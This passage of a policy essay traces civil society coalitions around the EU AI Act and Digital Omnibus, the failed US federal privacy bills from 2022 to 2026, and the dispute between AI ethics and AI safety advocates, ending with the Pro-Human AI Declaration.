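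Both camps got much of what they wanted on this point. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, and providers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks and report incidents. But the two camps seem to have campaigned mostly separately. They may have been competing, because trilogues settle a law as a package. There is no public evidence that Parliament made concessions on policing to save the rules on models, but the negotiators settled both in the same three-day session.

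Cooperation became clearer once the AI Act had passed. Companies can follow a code of practice to show that they meet the Act's rules on models. The code's third draft, in March 2025, moved risks to fundamental rights into an optional list. Two AI governance groups, The Future Society and Pour Demain, protested by signing CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025) with digital rights groups including ARTICLE 19 and CDT's European office, though EDRi did not sign. The warning argued that a mandatory list which included loss of control but left out rights would mislead companies about their duties. It also cited the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that AI safety researchers take seriously, as support for including rights. The final code, that July, only partly met the signatories' demand. It names four risks that companies must always assess, such as cyberattacks and loss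 of control, and requires them to consider fundamental rights when looking for others.

That month, nearly 50 chief executives asked for a two-year pause on duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door to generalised*. Six days later, The Future Society and EDRi were among the 43 organisations that backed EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). EDRi drafted the letter with CDT's European office, the consumer federation BEUC and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), according to ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025).

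### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission refused a general pause in July, but on 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and other laws. It promised that the package would save businesses about €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). When the package was proposed, the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, a third more than two years earlier. PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, cites Corporate Europe Observatory for the €151 million figure in *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*.

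In the days before the proposal, 127 organisations called it potentially "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". Those listed in Amnesty International's *Joint statement* include the Chaos Computer Club, trade unions and environmental groups, but not the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society or Pour Demain. None of these three signed Amnesty International's *Open Letter* either, whose 40 signatories asked legislators in spring 2026 to reject the AI part of the package.

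A missing signature doesn't prove that a group refused to sign, and much of the November letter concerned data protection, which is outside these groups' work. But the pattern suggests that the groups cooperated when each had something at stake. In July 2025 the companies were attacking the rules on general-purpose models too. The omnibus kept the timetable for those rules but delayed the high-risk rules, which matter most to the digital rights groups.

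The AI part moved quickly. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records the final vote on 16 June as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council adopted it on 29 June, the day of BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), and it took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis with eight partners, sets out what changed:

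- Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as policing, hiring and education moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products moved to August 2028. A system that is on the market before its deadline may escape the duties unless its maker changes it substantially.
- The Commission had wanted companies that judge their own systems not to be high-risk to stop registering them publicly. The groups fought this hard, and registration survived. But companies no longer have to publish their reasons or the countries where they sell the system.
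- AI in machinery moved to a separate product safety law, after pressure from industry and the German government.
- Assessments of the effect on fundamental rights survived.
- The Act now bans AI tools that create intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

EDRi and its partners still wanted Parliament to reject the whole proposal, because they thought that accepting small improvements would encourage further rounds of changes. They noted that the Commission had reopened the law before its main duties applied, without a proper impact assessment. The Commission's best argument was that companies were still waiting for technical standards on how to comply. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Parliament's research service found only one standard published by October 2026. The July 2025 letter had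 argued that industry dominated the standards work and was mainly responsible for the delay. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the law from the other direction, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real".

The data part is still under negotiation. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that some pseudonymised data, where a code replaces the name, would fall outside the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities objected, and the Council kept the existing definition in its position of 21 October 2026. White traces the governments' opposition back to February in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The privacy groups can count the Council's decision as a success, though the authorities' support surely helped. But the Council would let companies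 train AI on personal data without consent, on the basis of their "legitimate interest", if people can object.

The ePrivacy fight over cookies is repeating itself. The Commission again proposed that people could refuse tracking once, for example in their browser, and that websites would have to respect the choice for at least six months. This was the only part of the package that civil society welcomed, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and the Council rejected it after opposition led by Germany and France. Germany then voted against the Council's position anyway, along with Austria and Estonia, partly because it wanted an impact assessment first. The three countries could not block the position because a blocking minority needs at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population, and they have about 21%.

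Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the groups are now trying to persuade its members. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe announced a joint event with EDRi, CDT and ARTICLE 19 on the eve of the June vote. In November the European Trade Union Institute published a study concluding that the proposal would weaken workers' rights over their data (Turki 2026, *Digitaler Omnibus*). Schrems has returned to the method of LobbyPlag. In noyb's *Ranking*, published on 12 October, his organisation graded more than 1,000 amendments by its own judgement of their effect on privacy, so that voters can look up their representatives. The Greens came out best, at +17 on GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, followed by the Socialists and the Left at +12 each, while the centre-right European People's Party did worst. The three parties with clearly positive scores hold about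 a third of the seats, so the privacy groups will also need votes from members to whom noyb gave low grades.

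## The attempt at a US national privacy law

The EU has had a general data protection law since 2016, but the United States still has none. American federal law protects particular kinds of records, such as credit reports, medical files and video rentals, and leaves the states to regulate most of the data that websites and apps collect. Companies want a federal law so that they can follow one rulebook instead of dozens, privacy groups want one to protect people whose states offer no protection, and leading members of both parties have written bills. Bills failed in 2022 and 2024, and a third has stalled since. The hardest question each time was whether a federal law should override stronger state laws. It became pressing in 2018, when California passed a law that companies wanted Congress to override.

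### How California got its law

The campaign for the California law began with Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer. According to CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about?*, an engineer told him that Americans would "freak out" if they knew how much information Google had about them. California lets citizens put a proposed law to the voters if enough people sign a petition. Mactaggart spent two years on the wording and $3.2 million on getting his initiative onto the November 2018 ballot. CIO Dive reports that by May he had 629,000 signatures, about twice the number he needed.

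A privacy bill had stalled in the state legislature the year before, under pressure from technology companies. The initiative was harder for them to oppose. They had put up $1 million to fight it, and by some accounts were prepared to spend $100 million, according to IVN's *California Legislature Passes Most Sweeping Privacy Protection in Country* (2018). But they would have had to campaign publicly against privacy, and if they lost, the legislature would have found it hard to amend what the voters had passed. In mid-May two legislators, Bob Hertzberg and Ed Chau, approached Mactaggart about a compromise. He agreed to take the initiative off the ballot if the legislature passed a privacy law before the deadline for withdrawing it. After about a week of rushed work, both chambers approved the California Consumer Privacy Act on 28 June, by 36 to 0 and 69 to 0, hours before the deadline.

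The act let people find out what a company had collected about them, have it deleted, and stop its sale. In return, the companies won limits on lawsuits. People could sue only over certain data breaches, and for no more than $750, according to CalWatchdog (2018). Mactaggart thought the act didn't go as far as his initiative but was good enough.

Privacy groups were less satisfied. Advocates had already disagreed about the wording of the initiative, according to *The quick and involved work behind CaCPA*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Under the compromise, individuals could not sue over violations of most of the law, and companies could keep selling most people's data until they objected. EFF wrote in 2022 that it had "wanted more" from California's law and from the four state laws that followed.

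An ordinary majority of legislators could also have weakened the act. Mactaggart went back to the voters in 2020, and nearly 9.4 million of them approved a stronger version. It created a dedicated regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, and let legislators amend the law only in ways that don't harm privacy. His group, Californians for Consumer Privacy, calls this a "one-way ratchet".

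### The bill of 2022

By the summer of 2022 Virginia, Colorado, Utah and Connecticut had passed privacy laws too. EFF argued that big technology firms had become open to a federal law only because of this state activity, which gave privacy groups something to trade. In 2020 Cameron Kerry, a privacy specialist at the Brookings Institution, and his colleagues had proposed that Congress override (preempt) the states' general privacy laws in exchange for strong protections and some right to sue over serious injuries. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round*, calls preemption and private lawsuits "endgame" issues. Legislators have plenty of existing laws to copy on both, so resolving them depends on a political deal once everything else is settled.

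The American Data Privacy and Protection Act was an attempt at such a deal. The Democrat Frank Pallone, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, negotiated it with two Republicans, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Senator Roger Wicker. Its main terms were:

- Data minimisation: a company could collect and use only the data reasonably necessary to provide what a customer had asked for, or to serve a listed purpose such as security. For sensitive data such as fingerprints or precise location, the test was strict necessity, and companies could not use it for advertising at all.
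- Civil rights: companies could not use data in ways that discriminated by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability, whether or not they meant to. The largest would have to assess their algorithms for such effects every year.
- Preemption: the act would override state laws on the same subjects, including stronger ones. Lawyers call this a ceiling. Exceptions protected several kinds of state law, such as civil rights statutes, and one particular law, the Illinois act on biometric data.
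- Private lawsuits: individuals could sue for compensation after a two-year delay, which the committee had cut from four, according to WilmerHale's *Federal Privacy Proposal Advances Through House Committee* (2022). They first had to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and their state's attorney general, either of whom could take over the case.

The bill's largest change was data minimisation. American privacy law mostly relies on notice and consent, under which a company may do nearly anything it describes in a privacy policy. ACLU (2022) gave the example of online photo services that had used their customers' pictures to build face recognition software. Under the bill, disclosing this in the small print would no longer have been enough.

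On 20 July the committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2. The two opponents were Anna Eshoo and Nanette Diaz Barragán, both California Democrats (Pepper, *House committee advances bipartisan federal data privacy bill to full chamber*). Eshoo had proposed an amendment to replace the bill's ceiling preemption with floor preemption, which would have let California keep and strengthen its own law, but the committee kept the ceiling.

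### Why it never reached the House floor

Californians for Consumer Privacy conceded that other Americans would find "much to like" in the bill, but Californians would lose their regulator's power to enforce and audit, their right to opt out of automated decisions, and the ratchet. The bill would give the FTC large new duties without new money. The group also asked why the bill spared Illinois's biometric law but not California's, and noted that the chair of the relevant subcommittee, Jan Schakowsky, represented Illinois.

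EPIC had made the same comparison and disagreed. Fitzgerald and Butler (2022), in *Evaluating the American Data Privacy and Protection Act*, judged the bill stronger than California's law in several areas and roughly equal in most others. They thought minor amendments could fix the rest. The bill's civil rights protections had no equivalent in the California act, and its limits on collecting data were tighter. EPIC probably had the stronger case on what companies could do with data, since a default rule protects people who never opt out. The Californians had a stronger case on enforcement, because they already had an agency with guaranteed funding.

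Their argument persuaded Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco and, as Speaker, decided which bills came to a vote. On 1 September she said that Governor Gavin Newsom and others had told her the bill did not guarantee "the same essential consumer protections" as state law, according to Axios' *Pelosi rejects bipartisan privacy bill* (2022). A week earlier, 48 organisations had written to ask her for a floor vote (EPIC, 2022). On 9 December, 23 groups wrote to her again, calling that Congress the best opportunity for the next few years (Consumer Federation of America, 2022). Pelosi never scheduled a vote, and the bill died when the session ended.

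Kerry holds California responsible, and says that some influential members of its delegation would have defied Pelosi if the bill had reached the floor. It might well have passed the House. But nobody had introduced a matching version in the Senate, and Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, did not back the bill even though she had been part of the original talks. In July Swift and Miller (2022), in *Despite historic milestone, US privacy legislation may need tweaks to become law*, had already listed her and California's delegation as the two main hurdles. Pelosi's refusal stopped the bill, but it might have failed even with her agreement.

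### How groups with the same goal ended up on opposite sides

The first choice of the privacy groups EPIC, EFF and Californians for Consumer Privacy was a strong federal law that left states free to go further. But Fitzgerald and Butler observed that no such bill had reached a committee vote in either chamber in more than twenty years. Companies had little reason to accept one, since it would add federal rules to the state ones.

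Three outcomes are enough to show how the split arose. In simplified form, the rankings looked like this:

| | Strong law, states free | Weak law, states overridden | No federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business lobby | Third | First | Second |
| Advocate thinking mainly of states with no privacy law | First | Second | Third |
| Advocate thinking mainly of California | First | Third | Second |

Both advocates prefer the strong law that leaves states free to legislate, so they vote together when it is available. When it isn't, they have to choose between a weak law and no law. They disagree on that choice, so one of them votes with the business lobby against the other.

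No privacy group wanted a law it considered weak, but the groups disagreed about how strong a federal law that overrode state laws had to be to be better than none. Fitzgerald and Butler wrote that Congress should not pass a weak standard even if it left state laws alone. They backed the 2022 bill because they thought it was better than any state's law.

Suppose, using invented scores, that California's law is worth 6 points out of 10 to each resident, the federal bill 5, and having no law 0. Leaving out the four smaller states with laws, the bill would take one point from each of 39 million Californians and give five to each of about 290 million other people. The national average would rise from 0.7 to 5, so anyone counting only the people and laws of 2022 should support the bill.

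The critics' case depended on how federal and state laws would change over time. If the federal law stayed worth 5 points for twenty years, state laws would have to climb steadily to an average of 9.3 by the end to match it over the whole period. But a law that Congress never updates loses value as technology changes. If the federal law's value fell steadily from 5 to 0 over those twenty years, state laws would need to reach an average of only 4.3.

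EFF gave reasons to expect that sort of decline. It said the last comparable chance to pass a federal privacy law came in 2011, before TikTok, Zoom or the Apple Watch existed. States moved faster and copied each other. Illinois passed its biometric law in 2008, Texas, Washington and New York City followed with their own, and legislators in three more states were trying to do the same. By EFF's reading, the bill would have let Illinois keep its law but barred every other state from copying it. EFF did not reject compromise altogether, writing that "the perfect must not be the enemy of the good", but it wanted a stronger bill that did not roll back state laws.

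EPIC answered that California's law was not safe in any case, because a later Congress could override it with something weaker. CDT, Public Knowledge and New America's Open Technology Institute also supported the bill. The ACLU gave members no recommendation on how to vote. It praised the rules on data minimisation and civil rights but asked the committee to delete or substantially rewrite the preemption clause. Daniel Solove, a privacy law scholar quoted in *A Faustian Bargain* (2022), gave the bill a B+, though he generally considered Congress "a D student when writing laws".

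By 2022, EFF and EPIC had swapped the positions they took in 1994. In 1994, EFF negotiated over the wiretapping bill because it expected a worse one later, and EPIC refused to negotiate. In 2022, EPIC made an argument close to EFF's earlier one, and EFF held out. Each group's choice depended on what it thought would happen if the bill failed, so neither is permanently pragmatic or purist.

### The loss of the civil rights provision in 2024

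In April 2024 Cantwell joined McMorris Rodgers, by then chair of the House committee, to propose the American Privacy Rights Act. It was a new version of the 2022 bill, with ceiling preemption, a limited right to sue and, at first, much the same civil rights provision. EPIC supported it, and a House subcommittee approved it on 23 May.

Some Republicans objected to the civil rights provision. McMorris Rodgers removed it from the text she planned to put to the full committee on 27 June, and many of the groups behind the bill withdrew their support. Two days before the session, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 national organisations, wrote to her in protest with the ACLU and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The Leadership Conference repeated that letter's language in its *Leadership Conference Letter to Commerce, Manufacturing,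 and Trade Subcommittee* (2026). It argued that companies use personal data to decide who gets a mortgage, a job or a place at a school, so a privacy bill without civil rights protections "will not meaningfully protect us from the most serious abuses".

The provision had been central to the coalition from the start. Kerry credits it with helping to bring together the 48 groups that wrote to Pelosi, which included civil rights and children's organisations as well as privacy specialists. They had accepted the override of state laws in exchange for national protection against discrimination. Once the provision was deleted, the bill would still have overridden state laws but without giving them that protection.

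The withdrawal of support was only one reason the committee cancelled the session. Speaker Mike Johnson and the majority leader, Steve Scalise, had reportedly warned McMorris Rodgers not to hold it, and word had spread that Republican leaders would not bring the bill to the floor. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate committee, opposed letting individuals sue. The bill would probably have failed even with the civil rights provision intact. Removing it drove away Democrats and advocacy groups without winning over the Republican leadership.

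### The Republican bill of 2026

After the 2024 elections gave Republicans control of both chambers, the House committee stopped negotiating across party lines. A group of its Republican members spent over a year on a new bill, and John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced it in April 2026 as the SECURE Data Act. The bill would give people the right to see, correct and delete their data and to opt out of its sale. But it would again rely on notice and consent, because companies could collect any data relevant to the purposes they disclosed. Individuals could not sue, and regulators would have to give a company 45 days to fix a violation before taking action. The bill would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions, a phrase that American courts read very broadly.

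EPIC, which had accepted preemption twice, rejected it this time. Fitzgerald, in *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, told a House subcommittee in June that weak rules combined with broad preemption were worse than no federal law. That put EPIC back on the same side as EFF. Consumer Reports and the Leadership Conference also opposed the bill, and California's attorney general led a coalition of 18 attorneys general and state authorities against it, according to State AG Report's *States Push Back on Proposed Federal Privacy Law*. Americans for Tax Reform's *23 center-right groups urge House committee to advance SECURE Data Act* praised the bill for its strong preemption and for not allowing private lawsuits. Parts of the left and right had campaigned together for years against warrantless surveillance, but they did not agree on how to regulate companies.

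The bill's supporters had a reasonable argument based on state laws. At the June hearing, Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance said that 22 states had general privacy laws and that 21 of these shared one structure (transcribed in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*). Governors of both parties had signed them. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said that laws of this type already protected more than 135 million people. Adding California's 39 million gives about half the country, and most people in the other half have no comparable protection.

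Fitzgerald replied that the states' agreement was evidence of lobbying. Technology companies had helped write the model, which first appeared in Washington State in 2019 and failed there. A lobbyist then took a similar bill to a legislator in Virginia, where it became law in 2021, and industry groups promoted it elsewhere. EPIC and the consumer group U.S. PIRG gave Virginia's law an F.

This record weakens the case of the groups that preferred to wait in 2022. State laws spread quickly, but most follow the industry's model, and four years later half the population still isn't covered by one. The states have also produced some of what EFF hoped for. Maryland limits companies to the data they need to provide what a customer requests, and bans the sale of sensitive data. Maryland took its data minimisation language from the 2022 federal bill, which would have stopped the state from enforcing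 its own law on the subject.

The June hearing divided along party lines, but that month the committee's leaders agreed to put some privacy and data broker terms into a bipartisan children's internet safety bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill*, 2026). The general privacy bill was still in committee at the end of August. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) quotes Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, who called the chance of a comprehensive law before the end of the year "vanishingly small".

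Pallone, now the committee's senior Democrat, told the June hearing that he still wanted a compromise like the earlier two. Such a bill in the next Congress would need President Trump's signature. It would also face more resistance from the states, several of which now have protections worth defending. Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, was willing to support a federal law that overrode state laws if it was at least as strong as Colorado's. Other state officials could set the same condition, which becomes harder to meet with each stronger state law. Vermont's law, among the most expansive so far, takes effect in 2028.

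## The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety advocates

AI ethics and AI safety advocates disagree about which harms from AI deserve attention, and some people in each camp have doubted the other's honesty. Their disagreement is more basic than the one among privacy groups over the federal bill in 2022, when the groups wanted much the same law but disagreed about which compromise to accept. The dispute between ethics and safety advocates reached a wide public in 2023 through a series of open letters.

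### The letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute called in an open letter for all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The letter warned of propaganda, lost jobs and machines that might one day outnumber and replace people. Its longer-term requests were more ordinary, and included a dedicated regulator, independent audits, watermarks on AI-generated media and legal liability for harm. As Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) recount in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, the letter drew over 30,000 signatures, but also deeply felt criticism from researchers who were themselves trying to reduce the risks of AI.

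The letter's first footnote cited some of those critics. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, had warned that ever-larger language models used a great deal of energy, absorbed the prejudices in their training text and wrote so fluently that readers would credit them with understanding. On 31 March 2023 the four replied to the letter. They agreed with some of its requests, including watermarks, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They were concerned with harms that companies' decisions were already causing, and listed worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They attributed the letter's emphasis to longtermism, the view that protecting the enormous number of people who may live in the future is a moral priority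 of our time.

The two sides shared several demands and disagreed mainly over the reasons for them. They did not share the demand for a pause, which would have left all three harms on the critics' list in place. No lab paused, and according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), Elon Musk, one of the signatories, later founded his own AI lab.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no remedy, so it was easy to sign and committed the executives to nothing. Two weeks earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested to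 a Senate committee that the government license powerful models, which critics saw as a way to keep out smaller competitors.

The dispute reached government that autumn, when Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. More than a hundred organisations and individuals, including trade unions and digital rights groups, complained to the prime minister that the summit was a closed event, too focused on remote dangers, that excluded the workers and communities AI was already affecting.

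### Gebru and Torres on the ideology behind AI safety

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres took the argument about longtermism much further in a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, which grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The movements differ, but most of their followers expect technology to transform or surpass human beings, and many expect this to happen through artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of what people can do.

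Gebru and Torres argue that some twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve the human stock, helped to found transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley was one of them. In their account, the later movements inherited transhumanism's ideals and overlap in their members, ideas and donors. Both the people racing to build AGI and the people warning about it come from this milieu, so the warnings share the builders' belief that AGI is coming and will decide humanity's future. They conclude that developers should build systems with a defined purpose, which engineers can test, because nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything.

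Bristow and colleagues record two replies. The first is that the acronym lumps together distinct ideas, and the second is that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people who first worried about it believed. Both are fair, and the second is logically decisive, since a claim's origins don't determine whether it is true. But people choosing political allies care about more than logic. EFF's members in 1994 wanted to know whose interests their negotiators were serving, and an AI ethics group may reasonably ask what kind of future its partner would build after winning. The paper's final recommendation also doesn't depend on the history, and some AI safety advocates want much the same thing.

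### The arguments for each set of priorities

The best-known complaint against AI safety is that it diverts limited money, press coverage and legislators' time from people whom AI is harming now, such as patients who lose medical benefits because of faulty software, to a catastrophe that may never happen. Roytburg and Miller call this "deferred justice", since fairness has to wait until somebody has dealt with the speculative risks. AI ethics advocates add that the safety camp is better organised, recruits students more effectively and gets sympathetic people into influential jobs. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding a programme that placed fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Some safety advocates dispute that their side has more resources.

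A related complaint is about who gets to define harm. According to Bristow and colleagues, critics see AI safety advocates as a narrow group, mostly white, male, highly educated and well off, who present their own worries as those of humanity. Such people are seldom harmed by a biased benefits system or misidentified by a police camera. A disaster that strikes everyone is one of the few AI harms that would affect them, so unsurprisingly they rank it first.

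Critics also object to AI safety advocates' closeness to AI companies. A chief executive who warns that AI could end the world is also advertising how powerful the product is. Critics use the term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's own exaggerations. Talk of future machines also draws attention away from the company's recent conduct. AI safety advocates can answer that many signatories had nothing to sell. Hinton, for example, left Google that May so that he could speak freely about the danger.

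The case for putting catastrophe first rests on scale, irreversibility and lead time. If there were even a 1% chance of AI killing all eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, more than from almost any other problem a government deals with. Courts can compensate a person wrongly refused a loan, and regulators can fix the system afterwards, but nobody could learn from an extinction and try again. There is also no reliable method yet for ensuring that a very capable system pursues the goals its makers intended. If finding one takes ten years, people have to start before there is clear evidence of harm. To someone who finds this convincing, working only on present harms seems to ignore a much larger danger.

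The 1% probability is the obvious weak point. Critics object that people assign such probabilities without evidence, and often without explaining how the catastrophe would happen. The safety camp replies that critics have no better grounds for a figure near zero, and that critics tend to respond with labels such as "pseudo-religious" instead of arguments.

Bristow and colleagues think this disagreement about the likelihood of uncontrollable AI lies behind most of the others. They also find that AI safety work tends to be utilitarian, counting everyone's interests equally, while AI ethics work gives priority to people who are already badly off. The disagreement about likelihood surely matters more than this difference in values. Someone who cared only about the poorest people in the world, but believed that AI had a one in ten chance of killing them, would also want to prevent that. Many AI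 ethics advocates thought in 2023 that language models were overhyped, and one common dismissal was "spicy autocorrect". That view has become less credible as the models have kept improving. Their objections about who holds power over AI don't depend on it, and better models arguably strengthen those objections.

AI safety advocates also complain that demands for justice or inclusivity are hard for engineers to turn into changes in a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. In legislation, safety concerns are often harder to turn into specific rules. For example, a ban on live face recognition by the police is much easier to draft than a legal test for loss of control.

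### Does one worry crowd out the other?

In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They published their analysis plan before collecting the data, which makes selective reporting harder. Participants saw news headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits, then said how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

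This study is good evidence that the public can worry about more than one risk at a time. But it measures opinions shortly after people read a headline, and the distraction argument is mostly about the choices of officials, donors and editors, who work with fixed budgets. For example, a minister who is equally worried about two risks may still be able to pursue only one bill.

Government decisions offer mixed evidence on whether attention to one camp's concerns comes at the expense of the other's. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests and told agencies to tackle discrimination by algorithms. Both camps lost when President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. The EU's code of practice, which ranks loss of control above fundamental rights, better supports the AI ethics side, although nobody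 has shown that concern about loss of control caused the demotion of fundamental rights.

### How separate the two research fields are

Roytburg and Miller's finding that 83% of collaborations were inside one camp depends on how they sorted the papers. They started with 102,329 papers and kept those with at least one of 216 keywords, 114 for safety and 102 for ethics. They then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. They scored each remaining paper by the share of its keywords that came from the safety list, and each author by the average score of their papers. They excluded authors with only one paper, which reduced the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564.

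To see how much of the separation was chance, they shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors 1,000 times and measured again. In the real network, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected through five or fewer co-authorships. With shuffled labels the figure was 21.5%, so the two groups are more separated than chance would explain, but not enormously so.

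The study's claim that the link between AI safety and AI ethics depends on a few people is weaker than it sounds. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the camps, but they lie on 52.9% when the labels are shuffled. Most of that concentration arises because a few people write a great many papers. Removing the 200 best-connected authors cut the share of routes running through the top 5% from 88.1% to 50.8%, and cut it by about as much in the shuffled networks, from 86.4% to 47.5%. The study therefore gives little reason to think the links between the fields are unusually fragile. It also covers only conference proceedings, and a good deal of safety research appears first in preprints and blogs.

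Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them taken from the websites of 35 labs and research groups. They mapped which terms appeared together, grouped the papers by topic, and classified by hand the risks and remedies each one discussed. Ethics papers dealt mostly with injustice and harm that had already occurred, and safety papers with risks that more capable systems might bring. Papers in both fields raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. Some of the contrast comes from choosing papers by venue, so the overlap is the more interesting result.

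### Four ways of handling the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which people deal with the tension:

| Approach | What people do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Personal attacks drive away newcomers and anyone undecided |
| Disengagement | Avoid the subject and stick to technical work | Caricatures go unchallenged |
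| Compartmentalised coexistence | Share a venue but keep separate agendas | Problems that fall between the two agendas get lost |
| Critical bridging | Set out the disagreements openly and work together on chosen problems | It isn't always feasible |

They recommend critical bridging that starts with shared problems, and they leave the merging of communities and moral outlooks for others to study. They see some value in confrontation based on careful scholarship, because it exposes assumptions and shows whose evidence counts. Hasty blog posts and social media arguments mostly harden opinions.

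The scheme fits the record fairly well. The two camps were in confrontation for much of 2023, and they coexisted in their largely separate campaigns on the EU's AI Act. Their joint protest over the code of practice in 2025 came close to bridging.

But the ranking is a recommendation for researchers and may not suit campaigners. The left-right coalition against warrantless surveillance has lasted more than a decade on coexistence alone. Still, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see a danger that coexisting groups will borrow each other's concerns for show, which is worth watching for in any joint statement.

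### From the superintelligence statement to the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially every mental task, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The demand was clearer than the 2023 sentence, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were not among the first to sign. According to the institute's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the initial signatories included Hinton, Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The signatories were politically very diverse,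 but the text offered little to advocates concerned about issues such as landlords' screening software.

The next attempt covered many more subjects in one document. The institute held several drafting workshops and then a meeting for about 90 people at a hotel in New Orleans. Its programme, on the page *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), dates the meeting to 26–28 January. The institute published the result on 4 March 2026. In *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), published in The Verge the same day, participants say they did not know who else was coming until they walked in and found church leaders and conservative academics next to union officials and organisers from the Democratic left.

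The organisers chose not to invite anyone from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky of the institute told Nguyen that corporate interests came to dominate other events through their size and funding. This was a change from 2017, when the institute gathered over a hundred people at Asilomar in California to write 23 principles for AI research, which Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind endorsed. Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, told Nguyen that their former colleagues now ran corporations racing one another to AGI. The institute's critics had made a similar argument in 2023.

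The Declaration has 33 principles under five headings. The draft repeats one of them, which is probably why Dawn and others counted 34. AI safety advocates would recognise the opening group, which includes an off-switch for powerful systems, a ban on designs that can replicate themselves or resist being shut down, and the October statement's ban on superintelligence. Other principles oppose AI monopolies and bailouts, protect children from chatbots built to create emotional attachment, require labels on AI-generated content, give people control over their data, and make executives criminally liable for some serious harms. At least 94% of those at the meeting approved each principle.

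The institute wrote the preamble, which supports "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" and condemns "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. In a press quotation, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley of a "transhumanist project". Three years after Gebru and her co-authors accused the institute behind the preamble of promoting a dangerous ideology, TESCREAL, it was attacking transhumanism, the T in that acronym, alongside religious conservatives. Gebru and Torres criticise transhumanism for its roots in eugenics and Toscano for what it would do to the family, but campaigns have held together with less agreement than this.

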